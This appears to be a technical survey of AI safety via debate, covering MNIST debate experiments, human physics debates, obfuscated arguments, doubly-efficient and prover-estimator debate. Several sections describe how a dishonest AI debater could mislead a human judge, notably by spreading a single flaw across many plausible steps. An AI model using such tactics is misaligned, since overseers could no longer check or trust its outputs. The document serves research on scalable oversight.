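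It is harder to see how the judge should treat an ordinary, imperfect document. If each page independently has a 5% chance of containing a mistake, 99.4% of 100-page summaries contain at least one, so a judge who rejected any document with a mistake would reject almost all of them. Comparing the two summaries instead would require the judge to weigh their mistakes against each other after seeing only the passages the debaters chose. A summary could also be badly slanted without any single passage proving it, if hundreds of sentences each lean slightly the same way.

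Irving and colleagues recognise this difficulty elsewhere in the paper. They suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence, and the other could challenge any part of it until the debate reached a single consideration. They say this works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, as in prime counting, but may not give the right outcome in general.

Kovařík and Carey prove a more modest result. In their "feature debates", the debaters reveal facts about the world one at a time to a judge who updates correctly on each. If the answer depends on at most N facts, then N rounds are enough for the truth to win, because either debater alone can reveal every relevant fact. This is useful for a question that depends on ten facts, but if the quality of a summary depends on 3,000 sentences, the guarantee requires 3,000 rounds, by which time the judge has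 read the whole document. A short debate about a long document needs some other reason to work, such as a flaw that a single passage can expose.

The paper's example of a proof thousands of pages long is helpful because a proof can have only one first mistake, whereas a summary of economic research may have many weaknesses in no particular order. Alice claims that the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. By saying "first", she accepts everything before that lemma and can't retreat to an earlier one when Bob answers her. The two sides then break the disputed lemma into smaller steps until they reach an inference simple enough for the judge to check, perhaps one containing terms that the judge doesn't understand. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this and ask whether a debater could sneak in a statement that looks logical but contains a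 hidden flaw.

One can also divide the output and debate each part separately. Irving and colleagues suggest this for an AI that acts in the world, such as one operating a robot, with one debate per action because each action depends on what happened before. Kovařík and Carey remark that any debate about an n-dimensional answer reduces to n one-dimensional debates, which works in their model because every question has one true value. Without a unique answer, the debates have to run in order, as in the left-to-right procedure for choosing bits.

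### The MNIST experiment

Irving and colleagues left large answers to future work, but they ran a small experiment on questions too large for the judge to see in full. It used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw a whole image, while the judge saw only four or six of its pixels. The researchers had trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognise digits from randomly chosen non-black pixels.

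The researchers assigned one debater to argue for the true digit and the other to lie. The debaters took turns revealing pixels and couldn't lie about what a pixel looked like. Both debaters were search programs that explored possible moves with full access to the judge, so the experiment approximated optimal play and didn't test whether debaters would learn to play that way.

In one version, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one. In the other, the liar had to name a false digit before any pixels were revealed, and the judge chose only between that digit and the true one. Each win rate below is an average over games in which the honest debater moved first and games in which the liar did.

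| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Honest debater wins, any wrong digit counts for the liar | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Honest debater wins, liar commits to one digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, since the judge chooses among ten digits in both. Debate gained 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 points with six, even though a liar chose half the pixels.

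Commitment added another 25.5 and 14.5 points. Irving and colleagues say this is because the liar loses flexibility. A liar who hasn't committed can see which pixels the honest debater reveals, then steer the judge towards whichever wrong digit still looks plausible.

With optimal play, the whole difference between the two versions comes from making the liar choose a digit before the pixels appear. The liar then can't switch digits, and the honest debater knows which one to argue against. Choosing between two digits instead of ten doesn't contribute to the difference, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if it won any of them. If the six pixels were already fixed, the true digit would beat all nine rivals one at a time only if it had the highest score of the ten, so the honest debater would win equally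 often under both rules.

It is less clear how much of the rise from 59.4% to 88.9% comes from debate. Irving and colleagues don't report how often the judge would be right with random pixels if it only had to choose between the true digit and one false digit a liar had committed to. The figure would be at least 59.4% and could be much higher. Suppose the true digit was the judge's second choice whenever it got an image wrong. A false digit picked at random would then beat the true one in only one in nine of those cases, and the judge would be right 95.5% of the time without any debate. A liar would lower that figure by picking a more confusing digit, but we don't know by how much. Irving and colleagues also didn't test a single debater choosing all the pixels, so we can't tell how much the opponent contributed.

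Successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. The honest debater therefore couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a black spot where an 8 would have a white line.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could say anything but reveal only one pixel, so one could claim that a spot was green and challenge the other to reveal it if the claim was false. In informal games at OpenAI, the honest player tended to win. In their announcement, they called all of these experiments "quite preliminary". The possible answers were ten digits or two animals, so none of the experiments tested the proposal for 100-page answers.

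## The human debates of 2019 and 2020 and arguments whose flaw cannot be found

The theorem in the 2018 paper assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half of Alice's computation is wrong. People don't have that ability, and neither will any real AI. In 2019 and 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano led a team at OpenAI that had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew little physics. The team found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, but later found one it couldn't counter.

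In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the training problem to paying a physicist according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which would reward lazy and incorrect answers. They wanted rules that rewarded the physicist for being right. In each debate, one person honestly defended the correct answer and another defended a clearly worse one. They aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

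The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because the floating ice already displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. Each question had one clearly right answer, so these debates didn't test long outputs. However, the arguments for the answers could be very long, and this led to problems.

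At first, the debaters wrote free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the transcripts. The workers rushed, but the debates were still unreliable when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team later kept only judges who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

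### Pinning down a dishonest debater

Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them or steered the debate away from their weak points. The team therefore replaced free text with structured rounds. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four short claims and objects to the other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so the judge only has to decide one narrow point.

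Short claims are often ambiguous. Suppose Alice argues that when air escapes from an iceberg in a tub, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub needn't overflow. If it includes the air, a larger displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't change. Alice can switch between the two meanings depending on which step Bob attacks.

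Cross-examination is meant to stop this. The system saves a copy of Alice from just after she made the claim, and Bob can ask the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which step Bob will attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. Bob then attacks the step that is false under the copy's meaning or, if the answers are inconsistent, shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so the team suggested using a teammate who has read the debate only up to the ambiguous claim. In theory, cross-examination extends the 2018 result from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions where a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long.

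The team added more rules in 2020. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe arguments in which every claim is true but the overall impression is false. Bob can't answer such an argument by attacking one of its claims, so each round also includes the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. Bob can choose to debate that question. In the earlier example of a program that mixes metres and feet, he could use it to point out that two parts, each acceptable on its own, don't fit together. The judge also compares two answers instead of ruling a claim true or false, because some claims, such as "The King of France is bald", don't fit either label.

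Debaters also need to be able to say how sure they are. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob honestly says 98% while Alice says 99.99%. If the debater whose prediction looks better wins, Alice wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead use a logarithmic score, which measures how much evidence the outcome gives for one debater over the other. When the claim is true, Alice scores ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points, more than Bob. When it is false, she scores ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3 points, less. On average she scores 0.086 points less than Bob, so debaters who maximise their expected score should state honest probabilities.

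Somebody also has to choose which objection to pursue. The judge doesn't know enough to choose, and a dishonest debater who could choose without penalty could send the debate in circles. Under the 2020 rules, a debater therefore gives up a small part of their score to choose. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes explained that a debater who knows where the mistake is recovers those points on reaching it, while a debater who is bluffing keeps losing points. This rule only helps if the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

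### A flaw neither debater can find

Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed the water must squirt equally far from both if there is no friction, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to make a plausible case for the wrong answer. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this case was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault.

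Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong. A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid, but it has so many steps that a random search is unlikely to find a flaw, and neither debater knows where to look. Bob can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number with two large prime factors that are very hard to find. A quick test tells both debaters that the number isn't prime, but Alice claims that it is. The smaller factor must be below the number's square root, so she only has to rule out factors in that range. She picks a number X in the range and claims that there is no factor below X and none from X to the square root. She chooses X so that both claims seem equally plausible. Bob knows that one of them is false, but he doesn't know which.

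If Bob could always tell which claim was false, he could factor the number by repeated halving, as in the search for the smallest factor of 91.

Alice can also make many claims at once. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024), she divides the candidates into many ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. With 1,000 ranges up to the square root, 999 of her claims are true, and if Bob picks one at random, he catches her one time in 1,000. She can do this without knowing anything about the factors.

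The prime-counting debate worked because Bob knew the true count for every range. Barnes and colleagues consider what happens if he can count exactly only in small ranges and has to estimate the rest. Alice overstates the total and spreads the excess evenly at each split, so neither half looks worse. If she overstates the total by 8, there is one error in each of 8 small ranges out of 1,024. Bob has to guess at all ten splits, so he reaches an error less than 1% of the time.

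The same trick works without numbers. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can evaluate, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. One of these two claims must be false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. She then defends each claim in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and neither debater knows which.

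In a physics debate, Alice would look for sub-claims that sound like something an honest debater would say and that have about a 50% chance of being true even if her answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they can tell, such sub-claims can be found for every physics question they studied.

### What the judge sees

Now suppose Alice is honest and her argument has 1,000 steps. A dishonest Bob can say he is sure it has a flaw but can't find it, which is what an honest Bob would say about an obfuscated argument. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but so will nearly every step in an obfuscated one.

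Suppose the judge thinks the argument is equally likely to be honest or to contain one flaw, and checks 100 of its 1,000 steps without finding a mistake. The judge would miss a single flaw 90% of the time, so the probability that the argument is honest rises only from 50% to about 53%.

Changing the burden of proof doesn't help. If the judge accepts any argument in which Bob can't find a flaw, Alice can get false claims accepted. If the judge rejects an argument whenever Bob says it has a hidden flaw, Bob can defeat any long honest argument.

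Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would cause problems in a real debate. The honest debater could explain that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so Bob's failure to find a mistake is some evidence that the proof is correct. They couldn't find a similar way to identify obfuscated arguments in the physics debates. Honest arguments, like obfuscated ones, may differ from the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, since experts rely on intuitions that they would have to spell out for a layperson. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step being right.

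For comparison, they wrote out parts of two honest arguments. Each already had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. Where the arguments reached questions simple enough for the judge, the debaters' largest disagreement was roughly 100% versus 96%.

Small doubts like these are enough for the dishonest debater, because a 4% doubt about each of 30 independent steps leaves only a 29% chance that all of them are right. But the judge has great difficulty telling which debater is right about any one step. If "about 100%" means 99.9%, the logarithmic score favours the honest debater only when the judge is at least 98.9% sure of the claim. Barnes and Christiano say the judge often needs to be at least 99% confident, which they say is probably unreasonable. In section 1's terms, a rater who gets one question in fifty wrong is already too noisy.

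### Longer outputs have more places for an error

Suppose an AI writes a report with m claims and supports each one with an argument of N steps. If exactly one step is wrong, checking a step at random finds the error with probability 1/(mN). For 50 claims with 1,000 steps each, that is one in 50,000. To have a 99% chance of finding the error, the judge has to check 49,500 different steps, which takes 825 hours at one minute per step.

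Debating the claims separately helps only if Bob knows which claim to dispute. If he knows that claim 37 is false, he has 1,000 steps to search instead of 50,000. But he may know only that the report's recommendation is wrong, just as he knew only that RSA-2048 wasn't prime.

Honest reports also become harder to defend as they get longer. In a report with 50,000 steps, a dishonest Bob can claim that each step has just a 0.01% chance of being wrong. If these chances are independent, the probability that every step is correct would be less than 1%. The judge then has to decide whether each step is 100% or 99.99% likely to be correct, which is far harder than deciding between 100% and 96%.

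### Only small or robust arguments

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we may only be able to trust an argument if random checks would find its flaws. The argument must be either small enough for checks to find a single flaw, or robust, meaning that its conclusion holds unless it contains many flaws. If it took 500 errors to overturn the conclusion of the 50,000-step report, checking about 460 random steps would give a 99% chance of finding at least one.

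They express this limit as a complexity class. If the debaters can only do polynomial computation, the judge can only trust conclusions in MA, which is far short of the PSPACE and NEXP they had hoped for. In MA, named for Merlin and Arthur, Merlin provides a proof of polynomial length and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random choices. A debater must be able to write out the whole proof, though it may be too long for a person to read.

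A reader of the post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand and quote short passages from each other's during the debate. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out, so it doesn't get beyond MA. Later protocols used this approach anyway. Barnes and Christiano also note that anyone who has the resources to check every step doesn't need complicated debate rules, because a model that imitates human judges could read both arguments in full.

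They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this small or robust. Experts can often be rightly 90% sure of an answer without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Some of their knowledge comes from experience. A physicist might have learned from many problems that thinking about energy usually works better than thinking about forces. To defend that in a debate, an AI could claim that the approach worked well on the first half of its training data and on the second half, and invite its opponent to challenge either claim. Barnes told Filan that this is unrealistic, because an efficient AI would have discarded the detailed record needed to support such claims.

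### Short reasoning with no short explanation

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe the same difficulty in terms of computation. Human judgment and whatever an AI does are both computations. If the extended Church–Turing thesis holds, as is commonly assumed, rewriting the AI's reasoning in steps that a person can judge makes it only polynomially longer. That can still be far too long, since if n steps become n³, a 1,000-step solution becomes a billion steps. The AI may have learned an efficient shortcut from its training data, while the human-readable version could be about as long as the whole dataset.

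Expanding only the disputed part of a solution saves work only if Bob knows which step is faulty. Suppose Alice's solution has 1,000 steps that only an AI can judge, and each of them expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. The full version has a million steps. If Bob picks out a faulty step and Alice expands only that one, she writes 2,000 steps in total. But if neither debater knows the right answer at any of the 1,000 steps, Alice can make the answers up and get only one wrong. Bob then has to check all 1,000 expansions, which contain a million steps.

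Brown-Cohen and Irving explored a possible remedy in which Bob tests whether Alice can do what she claims. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. He knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy gets it wrong, he has shown that Alice can't reliably answer such questions.

Bob has to be able to invent questions that he can answer and that Alice can't tell from the real ones. This isn't always possible. Brown-Cohen and Irving give a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that Bob can't plant a solution in advance. A reader also objected that Alice could answer "I don't know" to the test question. The reply was that her ignorance would count against her only if the test question and the real one were related in difficulty, and that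 nobody knew how to formalise this usefully. Prover-estimator debate is a later attempt to handle obfuscated arguments differently.

### How general is the problem?

The human debates are limited evidence that dishonest debaters can use obfuscated arguments. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for what the team did, and that they hadn't robustly shown this. They had written a number of obfuscated arguments and judged by eye that people could get good at producing them. She could sometimes tell that an argument about mechanics looked fishy, but said she would have no such sense in quantum physics. In August 2020, the team advertised for tougher opponents in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, offering $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters.

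In *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, Rohin Shah wasn't sure the problem would matter in practice. He thought that whatever techniques people use to make AI systems robust might also work here, but he didn't say which ones and described himself as very confused about the question.

One reader of the 2020 post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the team's arguments, and whether the problem was specific to physics. Nobody had tested this systematically. The reader also suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but the honest debater's only reason for calling the argument obfuscated might be that the approach feels messy to someone who has solved many physics problems, which is hard to prove to a judge.

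A commenter on the 2024 post was more optimistic. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many steps, which happens to be easy with factors but may often be hard. If so, people might be able to recognise when it is possible. The commenter also suspected that a lie about something an AI had learned from data would soon lead to a contradiction.

The answer was that a weak form of the problem is common. It comes up in any task like "find me the best X", where Alice gives the best answer she has found so far and knows that more work might turn up a better one. Most requests for a long report are like this. In most such cases, though, Bob can win if he has more computing time than Alice, so we can give each debater extra time in turn and see whether the verdict changes. Factoring is harder because the gap between knowing nothing and finding a factor is very wide, and a little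 extra time isn't enough for Bob to close it. To rule out the severe form, someone would have to show that gaps this wide occur only in problems with additional structure that a debate can exploit.

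## Debate in which the whole argument is written out

An obfuscated argument works because it contains claims that neither debater can evaluate. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, which excludes such claims. Alice writes out every step of her argument in terms a person could judge, Bob points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, and the judge needs far less time than the debaters.

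### One wrong step

The debate is about a procedure M that everyone knows in advance. M can be a computer program or a list of instructions in plain language, and some of its steps can ask the human-judgment oracle a question. In the paper's example, a researcher wants a meta-analysis of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and run a particular statistical model. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires human judgment, while running the statistical model is ordinary computation.

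Running M takes T steps, and each step uses only a few earlier results. Alice writes down all T results and claims that the last one is "yes". If the true answer is "no", at least one of her results doesn't follow from the results it uses. Bob finds one by running M himself and looking for the first result that differs from hers.

Suppose the question is whether 4, 7, 2 and 9 add up to more than 22. They add up to exactly 22, but Alice claims the answer is yes and writes the running totals 4, 11, 14 and 23. Her last addition is correct, since 14 + 9 = 23, so a judge who checked only that step would miss the mistake. Bob points to the third total, and the judge sees that 11 + 2 isn't 14.

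For a record of T steps, the debaters' time grows like T log T and the judge's like l log T, where l is the length of a question to the oracle. The judge asks at most one such question. A record of a million steps takes the judge only about twice as much work as a record of a thousand, because naming a step takes 20 bits instead of 10.

The judge must be able to look up single entries in a record that Alice can't change later. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat this ability as part of cross-examination. Without it, they use the repeated halving from the 2018 proof. The judge then reads a full description of M's memory at each halving, so the judge's time grows like S log T, where S is the size of the memory.

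### When people disagree

If people disagree about whether a study is flawed, there may be no single correct entry for Bob to compare with Alice's. Alice therefore states the probability that a person would say yes, and a random number determines whether the recorded entry is yes or no. Alice gets a number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a separate copy of Alice. They add the two numbers and drop any whole-number part. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3. If Alice stated a probability of 0.75, the entry is yes, because 0.3 is below 0.75.

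The result is uniformly random as long as one debater picks their number honestly, so the other can't control it. For the 1,000 coin tosses from the 2018 paper, this means Alice can say that each toss has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, but she can no longer choose to record heads every time.

Bob can stop the debate at any step where he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. Suppose Alice says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a study. If Bob objects, the judge asks many raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. If Bob never objects, the last entry in the record decides the debate.

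Small errors in Alice's probabilities could still add up over many steps. The theorem therefore requires M to be K-Lipschitz, which means that changing each probability of a human answer by at most δ changes the probability that M answers yes by less than K times δ. If M picks one of 1,000 questions at random and returns the answer, K is about 1. If M asks all 1,000 questions and returns yes only when every answer is yes, K must be more than 630, because lowering the probability of each yes from 1 to 0.999 would lower the probability of a final yes from 1 to 0.37.

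| Protocol | Debaters' time grows like | Judge's time grows like | Questions to people grow like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, fixed answers | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Full record, fixed answers | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Full record, random answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The judge saves effort only if K grows more slowly than √T. In the example where every answer must be yes, K² is around 400,000 or more, so it would take less effort to ask all 1,000 questions.

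The K² bound also has a large constant. Even with K = 1, the judge in the paper's protocol asks for about 20 million answers to the disputed question to check that the share of raters is within 1/600 of Alice's probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3.3 million would be enough, but that is still far too many people to ask about one caffeine study. These answers are for a single run, which has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. The theorem is useful for showing how the judge's work grows, but nobody could run the protocol with these numbers.

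The proof is unusually well checked, because *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* restates it in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The Lean version uses different constants from the paper, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones.

### Debating a finished output

In the version of the protocol closest to checking a report or a program, Alice first hands over the whole output, w, which complexity theorists call a witness. The two sides then debate whether M, now a checking procedure, accepts the pair (x, w), where x is the task.

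The answer for a task x is "yes" if the checking procedure M accepts some written argument w. When human answers are fixed, these tasks form the class NP, except that M can also consult people. When human answers are random, the tasks form the corresponding version of MA, in which M accepts some w with probability above 2/3 if the answer is "yes" and accepts each w with probability below 1/3 if it is "no".

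Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one theorem for each case:

- Theorem 7.1 covers fixed answers. Given w, the honest debater runs in time O(T), the judge runs in time O(l log T) and asks a constant number of questions, and the honest side always wins. The proof reuses the full-record protocol, so the debaters' time should probably be O(T log T).
- Theorem 7.2 covers random answers and a K-Lipschitz M. Given w, the honest debater runs in time O(K²T log T), the judge runs in time O(K² + l log T) and asks O(K²) questions. Completeness is 3/5 and soundness is 2/5.

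Both theorems count only the work Alice does after she has w. They show that she can defend a good report efficiently, but she might have needed an enormous search to find it.

In the paper's example, the researcher no longer supplies a plan for the meta-analysis and just asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice has to write the plan and justify each step. The plan and its justification together make up w. M checks that every step is clearly correct and then carries out the plan.

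Now suppose w is the finished report. M checks that every figure matches its source, that every study meets the inclusion criteria and that the conclusion follows from the statistics. Alice submits a sound report that covers 12 trials, and Bob has a better one that covers 40. In the holiday debate, Bob could win by naming a better destination. Here his better report doesn't help him, because it doesn't reveal a mistake in the checking of Alice's. The verdict certifies only that M accepts her report, and M might also accept Bob's and thousands of others.

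A program can pass M's checks and still be unacceptable. Suppose M runs 500 tests and has a reviewer judge whether each function is readable. Alice's program passes everything but leaks passwords on an input that no test covers. Even if Bob knows about the leak, Theorem 7.1 guarantees that Alice can win, because M accepts the program. Bob can use the leak against her only if M includes a step that would detect it.

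The person who writes M can set a higher standard, such as a score of at least 8 out of 10. A "yes" then shows that this output scores at least 8. It doesn't show that no output scores 9, which is a claim about every possible w.

The guarantees also don't cover borderline outputs. As stated, the 2/5 limit in Theorem 7.2 applies only to tasks with no acceptable output, but its proof still works for a bad report on a task that has good ones, provided M accepts the bad report with probability below 1/3. If M would accept a report half the time, neither the 3/5 nor the 2/5 figure applies.

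Unlike in the 2018 proposal, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate after training, but without human judges. People would trust Alice's output as long as Bob didn't object.

### What a complete record costs

Obfuscation fails here because Bob can judge every step that Alice writes. Finding a flaw takes him about as long as it takes her to write the argument. If she wants to argue that RSA-2048 is prime, she can't just assert that a huge range contains no factors, because a person couldn't judge that in one step. If M tests candidates by division, she would have to write out more than 10^308 divisions, which is impossible.

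The same requirement rules out honest arguments that are too long to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their theorems cover only computations that a person could have verified by reading the entire record. They expect that very powerful AI systems may do useful computations for which no record of manageable length exists.

Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgment, but Li and colleagues point out that its running time grows quickly when a claim rests on layers of sub-claims. If each claim has q sub-claims and there are d layers, the running time grows like q^d. With 20 sub-claims per claim and six layers, there are 64 million claims at the bottom. Recursive protocols such as prover-estimator debate are meant to avoid writing them all out.

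The debaters also need to predict human answers very accurately. In the proof, honest Alice estimates each probability to within 1/1,200 when K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too demanding, and leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

### How many bits the judge has to read

If Alice's record is very long, it matters how little of it the judge needs to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity to measure this. For a function f that turns n input bits into a yes or a no, it is the smallest number ℓ for which some debate always gives the right answer when the judge reads at most ℓ bits of the input and transcript combined. The judge can choose each bit based on those already read, and the transcript can be any length.

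For an upper bound, suppose a circuit with s two-input logic gates computes f. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for the gate's value and its two inputs. This is at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates. A second method traces a single path through the circuit and needs at most one bit more than the circuit's depth, so the judge reads fewer bits when the circuit is shallow.

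There is also a lower bound on the number of bits the judge must read. Each bit can send the judge to one of two places next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can look at fewer than 2^ℓ positions across all possible debates. If f depends on all n input bits, those positions must include all n, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. Letting the judge choose positions at random and make mistakes up to a third of the time lowers this bound by only three bits.

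The main theorem is that the functions with debate query complexity O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some extra information that depends only on the length of the input. In other words, if a polynomial-length debate with a polynomial-time judge can settle a question, so can a debate in which the judge reads only O(log n) bits. To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice also write out the original judge's computation, so that the new judge only has to check one gate.

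For a million-bit input, the lower bound is around 20 queries if the function depends on every bit, and their upper bound is 43 if the circuit has 10^12 gates. They conclude that such an input requires only around 20 queries however complex the problem is, which is too optimistic as a general figure. Even 43 queries is very few, but the judge uses most of the bits it reads only to find out where to look.

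The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show that a real Bob could find the faulty gate. It also leaves out human judgments, which may take much longer than reading a single bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both as open problems.

### Checking the record without Bob

Chen and colleagues keep the full record but replace Bob with random checks. They represent the task as an oracle circuit, which has ordinary logic gates and ℓ special gates whose outputs are people's answers to questions. The circuit is ε-robust if, for every input, changing at most a fraction ε of the answers leaves the output the same. Changing an answer can also change later questions, so these and their answers are recomputed, and only the answers changed directly count toward ε.

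In the cryptographic version, the prover lists all ℓ questions and answers and sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list, so that the judge can detect any later change. The prover then gives a cryptographic proof that the circuit outputs "yes" with those answers. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random and asks people the questions in them.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the judge misses all of them with probability at most e^−2, or about 14%. If fewer are false, the output is still right because the circuit is robust. With ε = 1%, the judge asks 200 questions, whether the list has 10,000 entries or 10 million. The full theorem covers only provers that run in polynomial time, and it limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 1/2 per run. Another version works against provers with unlimited computing power but needs more rounds.

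Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no scheme with a single prover can handle every oracle computation. When one false answer can change the output, a few random checks will probably miss it, as in the 50,000-step report. Bob would find the false answer by checking the whole list, so the debate with fixed answers doesn't need robustness.

The paper also gives a protocol that needs only one query and no robustness, but it requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. The judge checks the polynomial at a random point, which may not correspond to any question a person could answer. This may suit a database, but there is no reason to think human judgment has this polynomial structure.

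Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with random mistakes, but it doesn't necessarily help against a dishonest prover. Suppose the output is "yes" only if all 1,000 answers are yes, and the circuit asks nine people each question. The prover can change the output by falsifying five of the 9,000 answers. The circuit is robust to only four changes, so the judge would need 4,500 checks, whereas asking each question once would take 1,000. Chen and colleagues leave open how to formalise redundancy and which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their protocols.

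## Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate is demanding for an honest Alice, who has to write out every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if her output is a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase), she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and the debate follows only one of them. The human debates of 2020 also worked this way, and they failed when debaters used obfuscated arguments. The difference is that Bob now only estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. If neither can find the flaw, Bob wins.

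### A round of the debate

Alice, the prover, first answers the question with a yes or a no. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small initial reward in proportion to the probability Bob gave to her answer. Each round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims. An agreed rule, the aggregator, turns verdicts on the sub-claims into a verdict on the claim.
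3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the sub-claims, which means a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false.
4. A trusted source of randomness draws one combination from Bob's distribution, and the aggregator turns it into a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false). If Alice said "too low", she earns the verdict minus Bob's earlier estimate. If she said "too high", she earns the estimate minus the verdict. If she said "about right", she earns nothing. Bob loses whatever she gains.
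5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim.

After d splits, a person judges the remaining sub-claim, and their answer replaces the aggregator's verdict. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for this judgment, so Alice can't adapt the evidence to the debate.

Bob loses reward for contradicting himself. If he gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, but his distribution over its sub-claims makes it true 90% of the time, Alice gains 0.2 on average by saying "too low".

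Suppose Alice claims that a broken pull request works. She splits the claim into 20 sub-claims, all of which must hold. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one sub-claim is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them, rather than picking one to attack. Each sub-claim then has a 95% chance of being true, even though the whole claim has no chance of being true.

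This is why Bob gives a joint distribution. If he could only give each sub-claim an independent 5% chance of being false, there would be a 36% chance that all 20 were true, which contradicts his view that the pull request is broken.

Alice gains nothing on average by challenging these estimates. If she picks a sub-claim and says 95% is too low, she gains 0.05 in the 19 cases out of 20 where it is true and loses 0.95 in the one where it is false. With q sub-claims, Bob is off by only 1/q on each true one, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that if Alice hides the error again in the next split, he is off by at most 1/q².

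### Arguments that an honest Alice can defend

A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against a correct argument. Suppose the pull request works and all 20 sub-claims are true. Bob again says that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. He is completely wrong about the pull request but only five percentage points off on each sub-claim, so Alice can point only to a small error in any one estimate.

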